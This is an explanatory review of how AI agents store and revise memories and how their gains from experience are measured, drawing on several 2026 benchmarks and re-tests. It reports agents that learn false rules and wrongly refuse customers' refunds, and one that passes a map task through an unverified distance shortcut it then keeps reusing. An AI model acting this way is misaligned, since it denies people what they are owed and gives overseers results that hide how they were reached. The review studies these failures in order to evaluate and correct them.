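An audit of a lesson can use evidence that appeared after the agent wrote it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models do this. Logs record each session word for word, while notes contain only what the model chose to write down as it worked. Between sessions, a model rereads the logs, then corrects and reorganises the notes. Anthropic calls this review "dreaming". The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) traces the idea to work by the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, on using a model's idle time to reorganise information it has been given.

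Anthropic tested the notes with the video game Pokémon Red. According to Qubit's Hungarian article *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude had to cross a cave from its entrance on the west side of a mountain to its exit on the east. Claude used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark, but its notes wrongly placed this building on the east side. Whenever Claude left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the cave. It fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

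The researchers then ran the offline review on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the session log, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. The comparison is useful because both versions started from the same notes, but it is a single case with a known error, reported by the company that makes the model. It shows that a review can repair a note, but not how often it does so or how often it damages a correct one.

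In another comparison, two Claude models each played Pokémon for about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and won one badge, while the much newer Fable 5 wrote ten files and won four badges. Sonnet's notes on battles and items went out of date as the game changed, and it once used 17 steps only to create and delete files. Fable 5 mainly wrote down strategies and rules that it couldn't read off the screen. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that each model played only one game. Fable 5 is also a stronger model in general, so the result can't show how much its shorter notes helped.

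The log of the kettle request contains nothing that contradicts the false rule, whereas the Pokémon log contained what the model needed to correct its note. An audit could find the error by comparing this session with another in which the agent opened the full history, or by checking the shop's database. It could also start from a customer's complaint.

The review takes computation, so an operator can't keep repeating it for every note. Anthropic's researchers suggest checking a note more often if it goes out of date quickly or the model uses it a lot. Some notes go into the prompt at the start of every session, and an error in one of these affects every later task. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, adds that too many such notes can make the model follow its instructions less well.

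### Building a wiki from documents

Offline review can also turn existing material into new notes. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal documents from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised a wiki over 128 successive sessions. The researchers scored answers to 25 test questions against a list of criteria. As the wiki grew, the share of criteria that a model met using only the wiki rose from 13% to 48%.

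Qubit also gives the results with a search tool:

| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| The finished wiki | 48% |
| Search | 53% |
| The wiki and search | 61% |

The wiki alone was less useful than searching the documents. Using both worked best, scoring eight points higher than search alone, a difference of about two of the 25 questions. The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question compared with search alone.

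These figures come from Anthropic and describe one growing wiki, so they don't show how much a second wiki built the same way would differ. The rise from 13% to 48% is also to be expected as the wiki covers more of the documents. It is evidence that models can organise a large body of text over many sessions, but not that they can remove false lessons or learn from failed attempts.

### Updating during use or after offline tests

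AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises against automatically changing an agent's behaviour while it is in use, even though a lesson stored straight after an attempt can help the next customer. Its guidance, *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, explains that feedback from live use is noisy and that a bad automatic update can reach every copy of the agent at once. AWS recommends collecting feedback, testing changed prompts and settings offline against examples of good behaviour, and releasing the best version gradually. It also recommends alarms for the feedback system, because if that system breaks, improvement can stop without anyone noticing.

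The guidance is about prompts and settings, but stored lessons raise the same problem because they also end up in the prompt. AWS gives reasons for its advice but no experimental evidence. The consolidation experiments described earlier offer some indirect support, because agents that updated their memory less often kept more of its benefit.

Delaying a lesson can also do harm. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, including 30 for orders that the recent list leaves out. If the kettle lesson waits a week for tests, the agent may wrongly refuse all 30. But if 200 requests concern damaged goods worth £10 or more, an untested lesson to skip the photo could lead to 200 improper payments in the same week. The best delay therefore depends on how much harm a wrong lesson can do, how soon someone would notice it, and whether the shop can reverse the harm. A wrongly refused customer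 can still get her money later, but the shop may never recover an improper payment.

Tang and colleagues' gate is a compromise between the two approaches. It tests each lesson away from customers, as AWS recommends, but stores it automatically and for all later tasks at once. A shop could release a new lesson gradually by giving it to a few copies of the agent first. It could also immediately store lessons about where to find information and hold back any lesson that changes when the agent pays.

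### Versions, origins and rollback

Removing a lesson is easier if the software has kept the earlier memory. Anthropic's service for running agents saves a permanent version each time a memory changes, and an operator can restore any earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. The company's dreaming feature, released in May 2026, also keeps the original memory. It reads a memory and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. An operator can compare the old and new memories before switching, which is useful because rewriting can damage correct lessons.

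Restoring an earlier version of an agent's memory removes every lesson written since, good or bad. To remove only the wrong ones, the operator needs to know where each lesson came from. washi4's *memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, an account of an Anthropic talk, describes records that show which agent changed a memory, when, and in which session. Tang and colleagues also store the tasks used to test each lesson, the results, and any later violations of the lesson.

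For the false kettle rule, an operator would look up every session in which the agent retrieved the rule, then every lesson written in those sessions. This search would find the lesson about customers who confuse this shop with another one. It works only if the software recorded which lessons were in the prompt each time. The operator should then mark the false refusals as failures, or the agent may learn the rule from them again. Staff would still have to contact the customers the agent had already refused.

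The Atari experiments described earlier support using rollback for agents that change programs. A wrong lesson in memory may be harder to spot than a bad program, because it affects only the tasks that retrieve it.

A fixed set of solved tasks, usually called regression tasks, can show when a rollback is necessary. In the tests of the falsification gate, leaving these tasks out raised the average loss on solved tasks from 1.3% to 5.2%. But regression tasks can also preserve old mistakes. If the shop files the false kettle refusal as a solved request, with "no refund" as the right result, a new lesson that makes the agent find the kettle and pay the refund will look like a step backwards, and the gate would reject it. Someone therefore has to check the expected results before using the tasks.

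That is a good use of a person's time, since one wrong result in the set can block many correct lessons. People can also review the lessons themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for Claude Managed Agents* reports that developers can let dreaming apply its changes automatically or review them first. A reviewer who sees only a lesson's text may approve one that is plausible but harmful, as GPT-5.5 seems to have done with the WebShop lessons. Showing the reviewer the original log and a few near misses would help them notice that "refund it without a photo" lacks a price limit.

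## Testing whether experience caused the gain

An agent's score can rise for reasons unrelated to its lessons, even if every lesson has passed a careful check. Suppose the refund agent solves 60% of requests in its first month and 75% in its second. To see how much of the rise came from memory, the shop can run a matched control on copies of the second month's requests, wiping the control's memory before each one. If the control solves 72%, memory added only 3 points, and most of the rise came from easier requests. If it solves 58%, memory added 17 points, more than the 15-point rise, because the second month's requests were harder.

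### What each comparison rules out

Running the same agent on the same requests, once with its memory kept and once with its memory wiped before each task, rules out differences in the model and the tasks as causes of the gain. The wipe has to cover everything that could carry information from one task to the next, including saved scripts, leftover files and searchable logs of old sessions.

If the agent does better with its memory than with the memory wiped, past experience helped. But the agent might have done just as well with the full record of its earlier attempts in the prompt. If so, the shop doesn't need software that writes, merges and searches lessons. Comparing the agent's memory with the full record stops being practical once the record no longer fits in the prompt.

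The benefit may also come from information that the agent could have had before its first attempt. To test this, an evaluator can give the control a fixed store of documents, such as the shop's refund manual, with the same search tool and about the same amount of text. If the manual says that the account page lists only the latest orders, the agent could have learned this without failing the kettle refund. The evaluator can also use a store of lessons from an unrelated job to test whether general advice or a longer prompt is enough to raise the score.

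Memory also uses computation, since the agent reads longer prompts and makes extra model calls to write its lessons. A control without memory can use the same number of tokens for more steps or more tries. In the ReasoningBank experiments described earlier, which came close to this comparison, one try with memory beat five tries without it.

### Gain, transfer and retention

Let M be the agent's average score with its memory and W its average score on the same tasks with the memory wiped. Then:

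gain = M − W

share of headroom gained = (M − W) / (maximum score − W)

transfer = gain on kinds of task that were absent from the learning run

retention = current gain on old tasks / gain on those tasks just after learning them

The evaluator measures transfer and retention on a frozen copy of the memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar measures and adds adaptation, which is how well an agent copes when its environment changes.

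The table shows invented scores for the refund agent. The agent handled missing orders in its first 50 requests and damaged goods in the next 150. It never practised exchanges.

| Kind of request | Memory wiped | Memory after 50 requests | Memory after 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing orders | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Damaged goods | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Exchanges | 55% | 60% | 52% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 69% |

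After 200 requests, the average gain has risen from 10 points to 14, but this average hides losses on missing orders and exchanges. The gain on missing orders has fallen from 25 points to 15, so retention is 15/25, or 60%. Transfer to exchanges has gone from +5 points to −3, so the agent would now handle exchanges slightly better with no memory.

Expressing gains and losses as a share of headroom makes them comparable across tasks. On damaged goods, the agent gained 30 of a possible 50 points, or 60% of its headroom. However, gains can't exceed 100% of headroom, while losses can be much larger. If memory lowers a score from 95% to 85%, the result is −200%, so one bad task can dominate an average.

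### Continual Learning Bench

Most benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring gains from experience, because their tasks are largely unrelated and a strong model can solve them without learning along the way. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) has six sequences of tasks built around hidden patterns that an agent can discover only by doing the tasks. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that knowledge from early ones would help with later ones.

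| Sequence | Length | What the agent can learn | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied channels accurately |
| Codebase | 19 bug fixes | The layout and test commands of two software projects | A working fix in few steps |
| Cohort studies | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival from an invented disease | Survival estimates close to the true rates |
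| Database | 40 questions | What obscure table and column names mean | A correct answer after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and price effects in three shops | Accurate forecasts |

In the database sequence, an agent answers questions about product reviews. Asawa and colleagues disguised the names, calling the column for verified purchases "vrf", and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries it used, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers where verified purchases are stored might need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to search again might need three and score 0.80. Because extra queries lower the score, an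 agent can't raise its result just by exploring more.

After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new price column appears for electronics, but the outdated one stays in place. An agent that follows its old notes will still get a plausible but wrong price.

The researchers ran most systems through each sequence five times with varied task order, and compared each system with its own results when it started every task afresh. The simplest system kept the whole history in the model's context. Three others managed their memory in different ways:

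- A notepad, which the model rewrites as it works.
- Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant.
- Agentic Context Engineering, which updates a list of advice after each task.

The comparison also included the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which shorten their history automatically when it gets long.

In the results below, gain is the average share of headroom gained, with 95% confidence intervals. The score column uses GPT-5.4's performance without memory as its baseline, so it also reflects each model's ability. Cost is for one pass through all six sequences.

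| Model | System | Score | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
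| GPT-5.4 | Agentic Context Engineering | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 10.2% | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 8.0% | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −5.6% | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Every system gained from its experience on average. The paper's summary claim that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems is a little too strong. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full history, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained slightly more. The results support the weaker claim that dedicated memory systems did not reliably beat keeping the full history. Agentic Context Engineering was the clearest disappointment, since it cost more than three times as much as full history and gained less than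 half as much.

### Where the gains came from

The averages combine very different results. For GPT-5.4, the paper's totals for each sequence give these shares of headroom:

| Sequence | Full history | Mem0 | Notepad | Agentic Context Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Codebase | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Cohort studies | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Database | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
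| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |

Full history did best on spectrum monitoring, where the agent mainly needs a complete list of the transmitters it has seen. Agentic Context Engineering gained nothing there, although it could easily have kept such a list. Mem0 was ahead on the database and codebase sequences, where an agent often needs one specific fact, such as the meaning of a column name. That pattern makes sense, but it is based on only five runs of each system.

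Gains can be small even when the memory works. The bug fixes come from two public software projects, which the models may have seen in training. GPT-5.4 scored between 8 and 10 out of 19 on them without memory, so there may have been less to learn about these projects than the benchmark's design assumes.

Memory can also hurt performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the poker game's standard bet) over 120 hands without its notepad and 115 with it. It won 285 and 317 without memory in its two other setups, so a lucky run without the notepad doesn't explain the drop.

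In the sales sequence, one agent overreacted to its latest results, even though it had years of sales history to work from. It decided that its forecast for bed-frame sales in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. The next year it decided that this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

### A baseline measured once

Asawa and colleagues ran the memory systems five times but each baseline only once, because the order of the tasks can't affect an agent that starts each one afresh. However, the model's randomness can still affect a baseline's results.

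The confidence intervals leave this randomness out. If a single baseline run varies as much as a single run with memory, and σ is the standard deviation of either, then:

reported standard error = σ / √5

actual standard error of the gain = σ × √(1/5 + 1)

The actual error is √6 (about 2.4) times the reported error. In spectrum monitoring this hardly matters, because all twelve baselines were almost identical. In poker, GPT-5.4's baselines ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds across the five systems, even though the cards and the opponents' rules were the same. Some of that spread comes from differences between the harnesses, but the spread still makes a poker gain of 20 or 30 big blinds hard to interpret.

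The notepad's 48% loss on the cohort studies has the same weakness, because the notepad's single baseline there was the highest of the five for GPT-5.4. Measured against the full-history system's baseline, the loss would be 23%, and the notepad's average gain over all six sequences would rise from 7.8% to about 12%. The full-history system would still be ahead, but by a smaller margin.

The published rankings aren't entirely stable either. Snorkel AI, which helped develop *Continual Learning Bench*, runs a leaderboard for it that shows full history and Claude Code, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied at a gain of 24.1%. The leaderboard also gives Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 18.3%, compared with 10.2% in the paper. The finding that experience helped these systems is much more certain than their ranking.

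### Learning within a stage and across stages

The sequences contain stages, such as the database before and after its change. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. "Stability" is the part from the opening task of each stage, when the agent has only earlier stages to draw on, and "plasticity" is the part from all the other tasks. With B for the opening tasks and O for the others:

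stability = (share of tasks in B) × (gain in B) / headroom

plasticity = (share of tasks in O) × (gain in O) / headroom

Stability and plasticity add up to the total share of headroom gained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, while full history and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, which suggests that its experience helped within a stage but helped little at the start of the next.

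Stability depends only on the tasks that open a stage. Just 3 of the 90 spectrum scans do, and one of those is the first scan, when the memory is still empty. Because stability and plasticity are each weighted by their share of the tasks, stability will usually look small beside plasticity even if the agent carries its knowledge over well. Stability is therefore more useful for comparing systems than for comparing with plasticity.

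Despite its name, stability is also closer to transfer than to retention, since a new stage usually differs from the earlier ones. Poker is the exception, because the agent faces an opponent who calls every bet, then an aggressive one, then the caller again, and later the aggressive one. Comparing the agent's profits from its two meetings with the same opponent, each measured against a control with its memory wiped, would show whether it still remembers how to play that opponent.

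### SCLATE: memory added to memory

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench are short enough for a model to keep most or all of its history in its context. An agent that works for weeks has to stop and restart, so anything it needs later must be saved. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *SCLATE*, built a system at Apple that simulates this kind of use. Its clock runs normally while the agent works and skips idle time, so 40 simulated days take about six hours.

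The researchers tested ten models on MetaClaw, a benchmark of 346 office tasks spread over 30 working days, using the Claude Code, Hermes and Codex harnesses. They ran Claude Code and Hermes without memory, with built-in memory, and with another system added to the built-in memory. The table shows average success across the ten models, calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
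|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| Built-in | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Built-in plus Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Built-in plus Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Built-in plus GBrain | 66.8% | Not tested |

Agents with memory outscored agents without it in all 70 comparisons, by at least four points. Each combination had only one run, but chance is very unlikely to produce 70 differences in the same direction.

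Added systems did worse than built-in memory alone in 11 of 50 comparisons. Eight of these were in Hermes, whose built-in memory includes skills as well as notes. Jung and colleagues fairly conclude that an added system doesn't reliably beat what the harness already has, but the added systems did better in 38 comparisons and tied in one, and most of the losses were small. With 346 tasks per run, chance alone could make two equally good systems differ by about seven points, even if the tasks were independent, and only one loss was clearly larger than that. The largest gain was almost 24 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with Mem0 in Claude Code.

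Part of an added system's benefit may come from compensating for a weakness in the harness. On LongMemEval, a test of recall from old conversations, Hermes scored 66 with the model GLM-5.3F and 51 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes's built-in memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised the scores to 77 and 74. With the same models, Claude Code scored 85 and 91 using only its built-in memory.

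### Leaks and unequal budgets

The no-memory agents in SCLATE could still search transcripts of their earlier sessions. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, while no other model used more than 1.6%. It also had by far the highest success rates without memory, at 63.9% in Claude Code and 73.4% in Hermes. Turning on Hermes's built-in memory raised Gemini's success rate there only to 77.8%. This small gain doesn't show that Gemini benefits little from experience, because the no-memory agent had access to that experience too.

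Neither benchmark gave its no-memory agents as much computation as its agents with memory. Mem0 and Hindsight make their own model calls to extract and organise memories, and the no-memory agents didn't get equivalent calls for their tasks. The gains over no memory therefore reflect the combined effect of memory and extra computation. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the largest gains, because thinking longer wouldn't let an agent work out an unusual filing rule that its user explained last week.

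If training has changed a model's weights, an evaluator who wants the original agent back has to restore the old weights as well as wipe the memory. Jung and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the first 20 days of MetaClaw. On the last ten days, its success rate without memory rose from 9.2% to 16.8% in Claude Code and from 8.4% to 18.5% in Hermes. Wiping the agent's memory would leave that improvement in place.

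### Stored lessons that go unused

A gain of zero can mean either that the agent learned nothing or that it failed to use what it had learned. In one of the cohort studies, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The new dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of these groups, but the agent had seen those variables in earlier studies and had relevant notes. It decided that the groups belonged to some other study, gave all 28 the same estimate, and scored close to zero.

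*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* names four points at which a stored lesson can fail: preservation, access, utilization and effect. For the refund agent, these could work as follows:

- Preservation: a later rewrite removes the kettle lesson from memory.
- Access: the lesson is in memory, but the search doesn't find it when a customer asks about a lamp.
- Utilization: the lesson is in the prompt, but the agent doesn't open the full order history.
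- Effect: the agent opens the full history and still gets the refund wrong.

An evaluator can usually use the logs to tell these apart. Another useful test is to put the right lesson into the prompt by hand. If the agent then succeeds, the shop should fix the search and leave the lessons as they are. If the agent still fails, improving the search won't help.

### Why the results differ

Continual Learning Bench and SCLATE both test Mem0 with GPT-5.4, but they compare it with different baselines. In Continual Learning Bench, Mem0 gained no more on average than full history, which keeps nearly everything in context. SCLATE compares it with a harness's own notes after the agent has restarted. There, adding Mem0 raised the success rate from 50.3% to 56.4% in Claude Code and from 53.8% to 68.8% in Hermes. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Mem0 could easily be better than a short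 set of notes and no better than the complete record.

The full-history result also agrees with the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which records of past attempts were often more useful than lessons drawn from them. The full-history result may not hold for much longer histories. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than those in many real deployments, and a shop with thousands of refund requests could not fit them all into one prompt.

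How much experience helps also depends on the kind of knowledge the agent needs. MetaClaw rewards an agent for following a few working rules that carry over from one session to the next, so even simple notes help. In the cohort studies, the agent has to combine incomplete and biased datasets to find a pattern that can't be seen in any one of them, and no system made much progress. The refund agent's kettle lesson is much more like a MetaClaw rule. Learning which customers are likely to commit fraud would be more like a cohort study, so success with the kettle lesson would be weak evidence that the agent could learn to predict fraud.

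The gain from added memory also depends on the model. In Claude Code, adding Mem0 to the built-in memory raised Haiku 4.5 from 46.0% to 69.7% but left Gemini 3.7 Flash unchanged at 79.2%. A team that switches models therefore needs to rerun the wiped-memory control, because the earlier gain may shrink or disappear.

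## Variation between learning runs and the order of tasks

A matched control measures the effect of an agent's memory in one learning run. If the shop wiped the memory and reran the refund agent on the same requests, the agent would write different lessons, and the gain could be larger, smaller or negative.

### Why a learning run counts as one observation

Suppose one of the refund agent's first ten requests involves a missing order. In half of all learning runs, the agent happens to open the full order history and stores the useful lesson. In the other half, it stores the false refusal. It then solves 70% of later requests in the first kind of run and 50% in the second, so the average over many runs is 60%. A single run of 1,000 requests measures that run's success rate to within about 3 points, so the result will be near 70% or near 50%. Another 10,000 requests in the same run would only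 make that measurement more precise. To estimate the average, the shop needs more runs that each start with an empty memory.

A tiny difference can make two runs diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by agents that do not learn. Attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the record. In one pair, the model wrote "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other, which led to different first commands, and only the second attempt fixed the bug. Without memory, such a difference affects only that attempt, but a learning agent can store its effects and carry them into every later task.

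Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured the two kinds of chance separately. They ran each of seven learning methods at least eight times per model and benchmark, froze what each run had produced, and tested every frozen result 8 or 16 times. The variance of a single score is then:

variance of one score = τ² + σ²

Here τ is the standard deviation of true quality between learning runs, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same frozen result. Averaging M tests of each frozen result changes the sum to τ² + σ²/M, so extra tests shrink only the second term. The table gives the ranges for ReasoningBank across the models tested.

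| Benchmark | Between learning runs (τ) | Between tests of one memory (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 0 to 0.6 points | 1.3 to 1.7 points |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 0.7 to 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 1.5 to 3.9 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0 to 1.3 | 3.9 to 4.5 |

Agreement between runs is not always a good sign, because runs can also agree when memory has little effect. This may have happened on SpreadsheetBench, where memory changed the average score by no more than 1.5 points with any model.

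### The Salesforce re-test

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) re-tested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank, which also learns from failures. The benchmarks were WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and also wrote the lessons. After each attempt, it received the benchmark's own evaluation, which avoided the errors a model might make as judge.

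The researchers ran every experiment three times in the default order. On the first two benchmarks, they also tried two random orders, with three runs per order.

| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, shuffle 1 | Not run | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, shuffle 2 | Not run | 49.8% | 50.7% |
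| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, shuffle 1 | Not run | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, shuffle 2 | Not run | 52.9% | 56.4% |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena had a p-value of 0.23, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large 23% of the time if memory had no effect. After the team added three more runs of each agent, the gain over all six was 1.4 points, with a p-value of 0.07. The added runs alone gave a gain of about 1.3 points, so a small real gain seems more likely than none, but the data are compatible with anything from just below zero to about 3 points.

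That is far less than in the original ReasoningBank tests, where memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate by 7 points, to 53.9%. In a newer harness, GPT-5-mini solved 55.3% of a comparable subset of WebArena without memory. Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods add less to an agent that is already strong.

Results in their appendix suggest that this does not fully explain the difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Salesforce harness, the success rate on all 812 tasks was 49.0% without memory and 51.0% with ReasoningBank. The starting point was only slightly higher than in the original paper, but the gain was 2 points instead of 7. The two experiments differed in harness, task set and source of the verdicts, any of which could have contributed.

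### Whether memory widens the spread

The team compared the standard deviation across three runs with and without memory, for each method and each section of the benchmarks. In the default order, memory raised the standard deviation in 17 of 24 cases, and in 11 of those by more than half. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. On the tasks that span several websites, the gap grew from 2.1 to 10.4 points, but 10.4 points is five tasks because there are only 48.

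A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate. If memory had no effect on the spread and scores were normally distributed, memory would still appear to increase the spread in about 12 of 24 cases, and by more than 50% in about 7. The 24 cases are also not independent, because both methods are compared with the same three baseline runs, so an unusually steady baseline affects both comparisons.

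In the shuffled orders, the spread with memory exceeded the baseline's in only 17 of 36 cases, about what chance would give. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) repeated the whole learning process for a team of agents three times and found a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a set of coding tasks, compared with 1.8 for a team that did not learn. The Salesforce data clearly show that learning runs differ enough to make reporting only one misleading. There is only weak evidence that memory increases this variation, although it is plausible.

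### The hidden easy-to-hard order

The default order follows the task numbers. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without memory in this order, averaging over 30 tasks at a time. In two of their three plots, the success rate began at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. The benchmark's creators probably wrote the simple tasks first. An agent that learns in this order can collect lessons from successes before it reaches the hard tasks.

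With the tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory on WebArena. The lessons it learned must have done harm, because meeting hard tasks with an empty memory should only have brought it level with the agent without memory. Compared with the default order, ReasoningBank's score dropped most on GitLab tasks, from 59.3% to about 46%, and on shopping tasks, from 52.8% to about 43%. On Reddit tasks it hardly changed. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank kept its small advantage in both shuffled orders, while Agent Workflow Memory lost about 2 points against the agent without memory.

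This argument depends on the agent without memory also scoring 54.8% in the shuffled orders, which the team did not test. Order shouldn't matter to an agent that starts every task afresh, unless nobody reset the test websites, in which case a post or address it changed could affect a later task. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) avoided this gap by running a control without memory in every order.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because shuffling changes when the hard tasks arrive but can also separate similar tasks that were adjacent. In *LifeMem* (2026), grouping tasks from the same scenario gave a score of 44.1 with GPT-4o-mini, against 39.6 in random order. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3. Caching new records and storing them in batches of five recovered 45% of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with the DeepSeek model.

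*Speculate with Memory* found the opposite on ALFWorld, with 42.4% accuracy in shuffled order and 38.0% in grouped order. Its memory was used for a different purpose, predicting what the agent would see next, and varied early examples may help more with that. Testing WebArena with tasks ordered from hard to easy, and separately with similar tasks kept together but the groups shuffled, would distinguish between the explanations for its result.

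### The spread of a distance shortcut

One case from the map tasks shows how a chance event early in a run can affect the rest of it. The agent had to check whether Duquesne University was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. The directions page did not load properly, so the agent took the coordinates from the page's URL and applied the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. It multiplied the resulting 21.7 km by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road, and answered yes.

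The grader required only the word "yes", so the attempt passed. The verdict was correct about the answer but contained no information about how the agent had reached it. The agent then stored a lesson that recommended this method whenever directions were unavailable. Ye and colleagues found that the earlier a lesson mentioning the formula entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved and used it afterwards.

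On the map tasks, ReasoningBank scored 48.6% in the default order, compared with 53.2% without memory, and the standard deviation between runs rose from 1.3 to 3.9 points. The shortcut would explain both changes. The researchers say only that it may have contributed, and they did not test this by rerunning the tasks without the lesson.

### Lessons the agent could not use

Other lessons recommended actions that were impossible in the test. The agent often advised itself to use APIs, although it could only operate a browser. It also stored advice to ask the user for confirmation. No user would answer, so the agent could wait until its time ran out.

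Some of the benchmark's verdicts were also wrong. When asked how much a customer had spent on a certain date, the agent correctly answered $0.00, but the grader marked the answer wrong because it did not match the expected "0". The agent concluded that it should look for purchases under other accounts.

The team tried to prevent such lessons by also giving the lesson writer the grader's criteria and scores, error messages from the website, and a prompt that ruled out programming interfaces and requests for confirmation. With all three, ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in the first shuffled order, from 49.8% to 52.7%, and by 1.1 points in the second. The default-order score stayed about the same.

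Ye and colleagues say that this recovered 31% of the loss, which roughly matches the published scores if the loss is the gap between the shuffled and default-order scores. If the loss is measured against the agent without memory, the share is about 44%. Most of the loss remained on either measure. The criteria also reveal what a correct answer contains, and a shop would rarely have such a list for live refund requests.

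### Other models, methods and benchmarks

The appendix repeats the WebArena test of ReasoningBank with two more models, again with three runs in each condition.

| Model | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

All three models did worse with memory in the shuffled order than without memory, but the size of the drop varied and was only 1 point for Gemini. Gemini's spread was larger with memory in only 5 of 12 cases.

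The team also tried a more flexible memory, in which a separate agent edits files of notes and skills. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks, success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. The appendix, however, reports a gain on SCUBA from Synapse, which shows the agent past attempts as examples. It scored 33.2%, against 29.7% without memory, and did better than either main method. This agrees with the earlier finding that records of attempts are often more useful than lessons drawn from them.

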